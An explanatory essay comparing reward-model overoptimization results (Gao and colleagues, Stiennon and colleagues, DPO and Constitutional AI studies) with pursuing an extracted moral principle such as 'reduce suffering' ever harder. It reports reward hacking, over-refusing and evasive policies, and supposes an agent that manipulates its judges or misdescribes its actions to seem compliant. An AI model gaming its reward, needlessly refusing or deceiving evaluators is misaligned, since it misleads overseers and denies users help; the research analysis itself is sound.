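# Reward-model overoptimization curves as an analogue for hard-optimized ethical principles

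## The comparison between a learned reward and a moral principle

Developers of language models can rarely score an answer directly for what they care about, such as helpfulness or truth. Instead, they train a separate model to imitate human judgments of answers, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. The answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps climbing, which is called *overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

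On one common view, people arrive at moral principles in a similar way. They judge that a surgeon should use anaesthetic, that nobody should kick a dog for fun, and that a landlord who shuts off the heating in January does wrong. Someone notices what these judgments share and writes down a short rule, such as "reduce suffering". An *extracted principle* is a rule drawn in this way from many judgments about particular cases. The question is whether true moral value would rise and then fall, as the quality of answers does, if an AI system pursued such a principle much harder than any person ever has.

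*Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) credits the picture to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 described moral norms as summaries of the common patterns in a group's judgments across situations. The picture is a little too simple, because people also have intuitions about the general rules themselves. In *Intuitions about Cases and Principles*, Galan Tames (2018) describes ethicists working back and forth between thoughts like "suffering is bad" and "I must help this person".

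### How a reward model works

People provide the training data for a reward model by reading a prompt and two answers, then marking the better answer. After collecting many thousands of these comparisons, engineers modify a language model to output a single number and train it until the answers people chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that engineers use a model because a person has to check carefully to answer a question like "How factually accurate is this claim?", while predicting that person's verdict with a model takes much less effort.

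The number is the *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *gold reward*, the score that an experimenter treats as the truth. In experiments, a large, fixed reward model usually supplies the gold reward in place of people, but in ordinary practice nobody has it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sets up the problem in these terms, with a gold reward that no one ever observes and a proxy that engineers fit to a limited set of comparisons.

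Engineers then optimize a model called the *policy*, which is in effect a rule for choosing outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training repeatedly makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Best-of-n* involves no further training. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This method is crude but can work very well. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, keeping the best of 64 answers outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

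Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both move the policy away from where it started, and *KL divergence* measures how far, in nats. If the optimized policy gives only the kind of answer that the original gave once in a thousand tries, and is otherwise unchanged, its KL divergence from the original is about seven nats. For a kind of answer that the original gave once in a million tries, it is about fourteen. Best-of-n increases KL divergence slowly, reaching only about ten nats even with 60,000 draws, so engineers who want to optimize further generally use reinforcement learning.

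### Goodhart's law and its four forms

This general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 1975, Goodhart himself made the narrower claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the everyday examples of test scores as a proxy for education and GDP as a proxy for welfare.

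*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. Its examples concern wind speeds and school tests, so the paper does not support the moral examples that follow, which are only illustrations.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise in the proxy score. Choosing the option with the highest score selects partly for real merit and partly for error. Suppose an agent ranks a thousand aid programmes by estimated suffering relieved per pound and funds the top one. That programme will probably relieve less suffering per pound than estimated, but it is still likely to relieve more than a programme from the middle of the list.

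*Extremal* failure does more damage. Very high proxy scores may occur only in situations unlike those in which anyone compared the proxy with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible causes. Either the proxy was always simpler than the real relationship but fitted well enough over the observed range, or the relationship itself changes beyond that range. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It would keep rewarding length after length had stopped helping. They expect failures of this type to explain most of the fall in their curves. Similarly, the moral principle "reduce suffering", applied without limit, is best satisfied by a world that contains nobody who can suffer. The verdicts about surgeons and landlords could not have revealed this problem, because nobody in those cases had the option of emptying the world.

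*Causal* failure occurs when someone changes a measure that correlates with a goal, but the change does not affect the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In ethics, the same failure occurs when a care home manager reduces complaints by making the complaint form longer. Complaints were a fair guide to suffering because residents of good homes complain little, but the longer form reduces complaints without reducing suffering.

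*Adversarial* failure involves another party with goals of its own. If an agent sends help wherever distress looks greatest, people who want its help have a reason to exaggerate their distress, and a ruthless person has a reason to threaten to cause some. The standard example, which may be a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Demski and Garrabrant add that the adversary need not be a person, since a search through enough possible plans will include some that amount to adversarial strategies. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to cause this kind of failure, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were strong enough.

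Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that as optimization gets stronger, the types of Goodhart failure appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If they are right, a principle's good record under weak optimization is poor evidence of how it will do under strong optimization.

### The analogy, link by link

Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), a blog essay, anticipated the comparison with ethics before the overoptimization curves were measured. It treats a person's moral sense as a classifier trained on everyday cases, such as stealing from the poor being bad and giving to charity being good. Utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities all fit these cases, so they agree about ordinary life but diverge at the extremes. The essay compares them to train lines around San Francisco Bay that share a stretch of track and then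 run to opposite ends of the map. It acknowledges that the statistical metaphor in its title is too mild, because a man with the strongest grip still has strong arms, whereas the best possible world according to one morality may be abominable according to another.

The essay contains no curve, and no claim that true value first rises with optimization and then falls. To bring the reward-model results to bear on ethics, one has to match up the parts:

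| Reward modelling | Ethics |
|---|---|
| Labelled comparisons of answers | Verdicts on particular cases |
| Proxy reward model | Extracted principle |
| Gold reward | Whatever makes acts right or outcomes good |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | Distance from ordinary conduct |

Each row is an assumption to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt every one of them.

Some philosophers reject the idea that ethics has data, such as moral verdicts, to which anyone could fit a pattern. *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, asks what "the moral data" could even mean. *Moral Overfitting*, forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*, argues instead that moral inquiry can productively build models much as science does, and so risks fitting them too closely to doubtful observations. In *Why health is not special*, Hanson draws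 a practical rule from the same view: the more error one expects in one's intuitions, the simpler the principles one should prefer.

Hanson's rule looks sound for describing noisy verdicts. Combined with Manheim and Garrabrant's work, though, it has an awkward consequence that neither source draws. Simplicity may protect a principle against bad data but also expose it to hard optimization. A simple curve through noisy points can be a badly wrong proxy outside the observed range, because the terms it leaves out may be small within that range and large elsewhere.

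A reward model and a moral principle match less closely than they seem to, because a reward model returns a number for any answer, while a principle like "reduce suffering" has to be interpreted before it can score anything. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a language model reads pairwise comparisons and writes short principles to explain them. The paper tests the principles by using them to predict comparisons held back from that process. When a language model applied the principles, its predictions were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A simple majority vote among the same principles gave the same answer as the language model on only 73% of comparisons. Better-written principles raised that agreement to 78% and improved the predictions by about one percentage point.

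These figures come mostly from preferences about chatbot answers, and many of the principles have little to do with morality. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which introduced the method, reports lists with entries like "Select the response that is concise and to the point." Verdicts on clear moral cases may well compress better into principles. In moral cases too, though, the counterpart of a proxy reward is a principle together with whatever applies it, and errors can come from either.

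Extracting a principle from verdicts may also involve more than fitting them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recalls the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that a judge's theory must match the precedents and also "state a principle of justice". The verdicts can also change. In the process Rawls calls *reflective equilibrium*, a person revises principles in the light of judgments and judgments in the light of principles until the two cohere. Tennant et al. (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, warn against equating this process with mathematical optimization, which seeks a solution to an already specified objective. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) does map one process onto the other, but it treats the policy's own behaviour, rather than a learned reward, as the counterpart of a moral principle, and repeated rounds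 of feedback and revision as the counterpart of reaching equilibrium.

On that mapping, training produces the principle, and the analogy with overoptimization barely applies until somebody stops revising the principle, writes it down and gives it to a machine as a fixed target. This limits the comparison. People who hold "reduce suffering" as a working rule, and drop it when following it would be monstrous, are doing something closer to retraining the reward model with fresh human comparisons, which engineers do to reduce overoptimization.

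The gold reward is the hardest part of the analogy to match with something in ethics. In an experiment it is a function that a computer can evaluate, but philosophers disagree about whether ethics has anything of the kind. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, argues that building simple, deep moral theories out of intuitions is most naturally justified if moral realism is true, that is, if there are moral facts for a theory to get right. Without such facts, the project may have no justification. A Slate Star Codex essay argues that divergence at the extremes is a problem only for people who think morality has to do with their own conception of it, since anyone who believes in an independent moral truth can simply do what is actually ethical.

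A moral realist has the clearest counterpart to the gold reward, the moral truth, but cannot look it up, and an AI system with an extracted principle still has only a proxy for it. An anti-realist needs a different standard for the principle, perhaps the judgments people would make about extreme cases after reflection. Both also face a gap that the reward-model experiment left out. Gao and colleagues point out that labels may differ from what people really intend, but their experiment captures only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels. Much of the serious disagreement in ethics is about the corresponding gap between what people judge right and what is right.

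There is no agreed unit for measuring distance from ordinary conduct. One could in principle describe how people commonly act as a probability distribution and measure how unusual an agent's behaviour is by comparison. But even for language models, Gao and colleagues caution against treating KL divergence as a universal measure of optimization. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting the score, and a tiny change in the right place can alter behaviour a great deal. The same is presumably true of conduct, since someone who speaks only in verse is far from the norm but harmless, while someone who behaves normally except for poisoning one person is still close to the norm by most measures.

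### Three ways to optimize a principle

"Optimizing a principle" can mean training, selection or planning, and the analogy fits some of these better than others. *Optimization pressure* is the general term for how strongly any of them optimizes a target.

In training, a grader scores how well each answer adheres to the principle, and the policy learns to raise that score. If the principle is "reduce suffering" and a user writes about a dying parent, the policy would learn to produce whatever the grader scores as compassionate. This is close to the set-up that Gao and colleagues studied, but with a second source of error, since the grader can misread the principle and the principle can misstate what matters. The resulting problems would probably resemble those of ordinary reward models. RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes answers that become verbose and confident-sounding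 without being any more helpful.

Selection does not change the policy, so any reply the system sends is one the original policy might have written anyway. The system writes, say, 64 replies to the grieving user and sends the one that best fits the principle. This is best-of-n with a moral criterion, and the number of replies limits the optimization pressure.

Planning differs because the agent applies the principle to states of the world. In the simplest form, which Demski and Garrabrant describe, the agent takes a function from actions to scores and chooses the action with the highest score. An agent that plans by "reduce suffering" has no reason to write a kind letter if sedating the user would score higher, and nothing in the procedure keeps it near ordinary conduct. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* warns that a powerful agent of this sort will in effect seek out the places where its proxy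 overestimates the true value, which magnifies any mistake in the definition of the goal.

Gao and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and listed other ways of applying optimization pressure as future work. Extending their curves to an agent that plans therefore requires a second inference, in addition to the one from rewards to ethics.

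## The 2022 experiment that measured reward rising and then falling

Human raters saw overoptimization before anyone measured it in detail. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI language models to summarize Reddit posts in a few dozen words, using a reward model trained on raters' comparisons. Moderate optimization against this reward model worked well. Raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the ones written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

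To test how far a policy could raise the score, the team then trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, which had learned from about 47,000 comparisons. The policies differed in how heavily training penalized KL divergence from the starting model, with a lighter penalty allowing more optimization. Raters compared each policy's summaries with the original authors' summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse while their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the raters' choices.

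The most heavily optimized policy had moved about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 to 18 for the policies the team used for its main results. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used almost the same text, including the misspellings and a closing "pls halp". The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

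A separate check suggests where the pleas came from. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model of the same size as the one in the experiment preferred the summaries with the added question about two-thirds of the time. The team does not connect this bias with the garbled summaries, but those summaries look like the same error taken to an extreme. The error would do little damage among ordinary summaries, because few of them end with an irrelevant question, but a policy in training can add one to every summary.

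The team also tried ROUGE, a much cruder proxy that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When they used best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with the learned reward models.

### Replacing the raters with a model

Measuring the whole curve with human raters would have cost too much, because detecting small differences in quality takes a great many comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the gold reward.

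The researchers first had a policy write two answers to each prompt, with prompts covering a broad range of everyday instructions. The gold model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score always counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 artificial comparisons. The researchers held back 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and recorded the gold reward during optimization. They set the reward scales so that the starting policy averaged zero and one unit of gold reward was one standard deviation.

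The paper uses a small proxy of 12 million parameters to follow one prompt in detail, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers drawn | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On a single prompt the gold reward fluctuates, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts. The last row also shows that the gold model can be wrong, since it scored the pothole answer above the correct one.

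### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the gold reward for each method of optimization. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α is how much real improvement each step away from the starting policy brings, and β is how quickly that improvement turns into harm.

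The team chose both formulas because they fit the data, without deriving them from a theory. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

The formulas also give the distance at which optimization should stop. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (By the formula, α/(2β) is the distance at which the maximum occurs, though a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence.

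For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β exp(α/β − 1). The policy loses the whole gain at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Past that point, its answers are worse on average than before optimization.

As an illustration, suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These are invented values, not measurements.

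| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten draws, and the fall after the peak is slow. At 60,000 draws, two-thirds of the peak gain remains. If a moral principle behaved like this, which nobody has shown, an agent that picked the best of many ordinary actions would lose some of the principle's benefit long before it did net harm. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also invented values, the gain peaks at about 7 nats and falls to zero at about 55.

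Both formulas also fall without limit as d grows, and Gao and colleagues describe the eventual loss as unbounded. This follows from the equations, and no finite set of runs could confirm it. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula fails at the start of the curve, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They tried versions without this fault, but those either predicted the later part of the curve less well or needed an extra constant.

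### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold reward fell. With reinforcement learning, proxy size hardly affected α, but β shrank steadily as the proxy grew. A small reduction in β moves the formula's peak a long way. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. The threshold is specific to these models and this task, so it can't be used to estimate how many verdicts a moral principle needs.

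Policy size mattered less than the authors expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. If that held generally, a more capable agent would not exploit the flaws in a principle any sooner than a less capable one. But two sizes are thin evidence for that conclusion, and a later result fits it less well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained policies of three sizes without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The 2.8-billion policy overoptimized severely at KL divergences where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion policies did not immediately collapse.

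#### Penalizing distance from the starting policy

Engineers commonly add a KL divergence penalty to the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like stopping training early. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same with or without it. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

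Whether a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence is still disputed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length introduction to the field, states that it does. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, training with a well-tuned penalty stayed stable where training without one often did not, but early stopping could also explain much of that stability.

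Suppose designers penalize an agent for departing from ordinary conduct while it pursues the principle "reduce suffering". If Gao and colleagues' result carried over to ethics, the penalty would stop the agent before it reached the worst actions. But it would not make the principle a better guide at any given distance from ordinary conduct, so the designers would still have to know how far to let the agent depart from it.

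#### Refreshing the feedback

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should help more. Gao and colleagues worked out how much, on two simplifying assumptions: that α and β stay the same from round to round, and that the distances covered in each round add up. If the policy covers a total distance d in k rounds, with a freshly trained reward model for each, then each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

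R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing the feedback therefore adds βd log k to the final gold reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round that reaches d = 7.4 loses its entire gain. Splitting the same distance into two rounds leaves a gain of about 2.6, nearly twice the most that one round could achieve. The formula predicts ever larger gains from more rounds, so it must break down somewhere, as the authors say.

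Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested refreshed feedback, again with a large reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the current policy's answers, trained a new proxy on comparison data and optimized the policy against it. Overoptimization shrank from round toround. In most versions of the method, the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimization after four. Training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was also reliable, but policies that continued from an overoptimized state often failed to recover.

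The moral counterpart would be to show people the unusual situations that a principle has begun to produce and ask them for new verdicts. This is an inference from the experiments, and the two cases differ in practice because Wolf and colleagues could always go back to the original policy. If an agent pursuing "reduce suffering" has already changed a hospital or a country, new verdicts may improve the principle without undoing the damage.

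### The same curve without a separate reward model

Overoptimization also appears when there is no separate reward model to exploit. By 2024, many developers were using methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The reward is implicit in how much the policy has raised or lowered the probability of each answer.

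Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on the Reddit summaries, using policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They varied how far training could move each policy from its starting point. As a stand-in for gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries to the ones in the dataset.

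All three methods produced an inverted U. Policies with the most freedom to move often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then deteriorated. But the largest policy, trained with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between preferred and rejected answers, showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data do not show which is right.

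Small policies overoptimized more than large ones here. This may only appear to contradict the earlier finding on policy size, because in these methods the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger proxy, and Gao and colleagues had already found that larger proxies overoptimize less.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example that applies to any set of verdicts. Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy fits these data best by treating A and B equally. It can give each of them half the time, or give neither and always answer C, which nobody has judged. DPO gives both policies the same score. In a slightly larger test, with a single comparison between two sequences of actions, the trained policies put substantial probability on sequences outside the data.

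Moral verdicts have the same gap when a model learns from them directly. Two people may disagree about whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth or soften it. Their disagreement doesn't cover sedating the patient so that the question never comes up. A person would rule that out without being asked, but a training method needs another source for that judgment.

Tests from 2026 have continued to use large reward models in place of human judges. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three kinds of proxy by drawing up to 405 answers per prompt. The answers chosen by the standard proxy had the highest proxy rewards of the three and the lowest gold rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which relates performance to the amount of preference data, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and left tests with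 human preferences to future work. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that overoptimization persists across reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among answers.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself, at least in the simplest case. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that each extra unit of proxy reward then brings, on average, this much extra gold reward:

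variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the policy gets half a unit of real improvement for every unit of improvement in the proxy. The fraction is always positive, so the gold reward never falls. The authors see this pattern, called regressional failure, in the early part of the curve, where the gold reward already rises more slowly than the proxy reward.

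Since the measured curves did fall, either the noise had a different distribution or something else caused the fall. Some kinds of random error can produce a fall, but Gao and colleagues attributed most of it to extremal failure. They gave the example of a proxy that keeps rewarding length, and in other experiments they had seen optimized policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. β shrank as the proxies got larger, which fits this explanation because a better model should score unfamiliar answers more accurately. Still, this is an interpretation of the curves, and the experiment did not isolate the cause.

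Researchers also disagree about whether a fall is inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) in effect replies that the curve can take several shapes when the proxy is imperfect. For example, a proxy that scores every answer exactly ten points too high still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n always picks the best answer in its sample. The paper lists other possibilities, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point, which can be a peak or a trough, for best-of-n and similar methods.

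The claim of inevitability may be fair for learned reward models as engineers build them, since their errors are never as harmless as a constant error of ten points. It does not automatically apply to moral principles. It is easy to show that "reduce suffering" is imperfect, but this does not establish that pursuing it harder will eventually make things worse. That depends on whether the principle's errors favour the actions a hard-optimizing agent would choose.

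The curves also do not cover adversarial failure, which Gao and colleagues suspected might begin with a sudden change in behaviour. A moral agent might learn to manipulate its evaluation by influencing the people who judge it, or by describing its actions so that they appear to satisfy the principle. The experiment gives no estimate of when such manipulation would begin or how much harm it would do.

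### When the verdicts themselves are wrong

Labels can differ from what people want in ordinary ways. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people watching approved, so their labels rewarded the appearance. In the 2022 experiment, such a mistake could not count against the policy, because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final score. The gold model's high score for the pothole therefore counted as a success.

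Stiennon and colleagues faced the same problem with human raters. In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. The new team gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work, until raters agreed with researchers about 77% of the time, compared with about 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. This worked because the researchers could decide what a good summary was. They doubted that the same approach would be appropriate where people disagree about how a model should behave, and proposed that the affected groups help define good behaviour instead.

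The gap between labels and intentions matters more for ethics than manipulation does, because it affects even an honest agent whose principle fits every verdict perfectly. Suppose a society's verdicts ignore the suffering of animals. A larger proxy, more verdicts and fresh verdicts would all help an agent match what that society thinks, and so ignore animals more reliably. Its score against the verdicts could rise without ever falling, while farms became steadily crueller.

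A score based on people's verdicts can also fall when an agent is acting well. People in a society that accepts slavery might still agree, from many other cases, that needless suffering is wrong. An agent that pursued this principle consistently would oppose slavery, and the society would disapprove. On a graph like the one from 2022, the agent's score would rise while it did things that everyone already approved of, then fall as it began to free people, just as it would under overoptimization. No source here draws this conclusion, but if verdicts are the gold reward, a fall in approval could mean either that the agent has pushed the principle too far or that the principle is better than the verdicts it came from.

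## Language models trained on written ethical principles

The 2022 experiment used everyday instructions, so its gold reward had no particular connection with ethics. Closer evidence comes from projects whose proxy reward scores how well an answer meets an ethical standard, such as avoiding harm. In several of these, further training made the model worse. Most of the researchers recorded symptoms of overoptimization without measuring a whole curve, and those who measured one used medical and scientific criteria instead of moral ones.

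### Training for harmlessness

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with an unwritten standard. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. To test harmlessness, the crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into using abusive language or helping with crimes such as bank robbery, and at each turn they picked the *more harmful* of two answers. The researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

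To check for overoptimization, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized policies against the first reward model and scored the results with the second. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policy higher than the second. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization than small ones, as Gao and colleagues later found.

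The experiment mainly shows two scores diverging, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall. Bai and colleagues do not consider this result conclusive, because reward models trained on data from the same source can share blind spots. The experiment also covered helpfulness and harmlessness together, so it gives no estimate of how far one could optimize for harmlessness alone.

In the same runs, the reward rose for much of training roughly in proportion to d, Gao and colleagues' symbol for the square root of the KL divergence. The researchers explain this by considering a small change of size ε to the policy. The reward changes in proportion to ε because the starting policy had not already been optimized for this reward. KL divergence is zero at the starting point and cannot be negative, so it grows in proportion to ε². The reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence,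 and doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence. This pattern describes only the proxy reward, so it can't be used to predict where true quality would start to fall.

The clearest problem appeared earlier in the project, when many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. Harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

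The researchers blamed the way they had collected the data. A policy can earn a very good harmlessness score by recognizing a harmful request and replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful. Because the crowdworkers had always picked the worse answer, the policy learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply would look like. The researchers had hoped it would act like a hostage negotiator, explaining what is wrong with a request and trying to talk the person out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

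This looks like extremal failure, since the policy had moved into a range of scores where the reward model had few training examples. However, the evidence that the answers became worse is the researchers' own observation, and they did not report how often the exaggerated replies occurred at each stage of training.

### Putting the principles in writing

Later in 2022, Anthropic replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that consulted written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, called the list of principles a constitution. It had 16 entries about harmlessness, many of them similar, which the researchers had chosen in a fairly ad hoc way. The method works as follows:

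1. A helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it might recommend an app.
2. The model criticizes its own answer in the light of a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. It can repeat this step several times.
3. The researchers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each of about 183,000 harmful prompts. A separate *feedback model* reads both answers along with one randomly drawn principle, then answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
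5. The feedback model's probabilities become the label. If it gives answer A a 70% probability, the label is 70% for A.
6. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and on about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then optimize the policy against it.

The proxy reward is two steps away from the written principle. The feedback model interprets the principle, and the reward model imitates the feedback model. Either step can introduce errors, even if the principle is sound.

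Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But with too much training, it could become overly harsh or add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then told the questioner, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues describe this as an example of Goodhart's law. They give examples of the problem but don't plot an overoptimization curve or report how common it was.

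Several changes seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading the answers. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, the probabilities it produced as training labels were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them learned to give more extreme answers. Restricting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the policy better behaved. The labels therefore contributed to the harshness, since making them less confident reduced it even when the principles stayed the same.

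The study does contain a falling curve, but it is for the helpful and harmless policy, which was trained on human labels. Crowdworkers compared versions of each policy, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The helpful and harmless policy's harmlessness score fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the policy had become increasingly evasive. The crowdworkers in these tests were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Those who had supplied the training data were not told this, and had probably rewarded evasion.

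The same policy kept improving on a second measure, a model's prediction of how harmful a person would rate the conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. Evasive answers did well on this measure. More training therefore made the policy better or worse depending on whether evasiveness counted against it. The experimenters had changed their minds about whether to penalize evasiveness between collecting the training data and running the tests.

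### One principle about what is best for humanity

A constitution of 16 rules about harm is quite different from a single principle like "reduce suffering". Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested a closer match in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". They worded it as nine questions, one of which asked which answer someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer. For each comparison, the feedback model received one of the nine at random.

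The nearly 98,000 prompts tested for worrying traits in an AI system, such as a stated desire for power or survival. For comparison, the researchers wrote a second constitution that named five such traits directly, with principles like "Which of these responses indicates less of a desire for power and control?" They trained 175-billion-parameter reward models on each constitution.

The specific principles worked slightly better on the traits they named. The general principle did almost as well on some traits, but its accuracy was only about 60% on an AI system's insistence on having an identity of its own. This may be because that trait's connection to the good of humanity is less obvious. The general principle also seemed to work only with the largest reward model.

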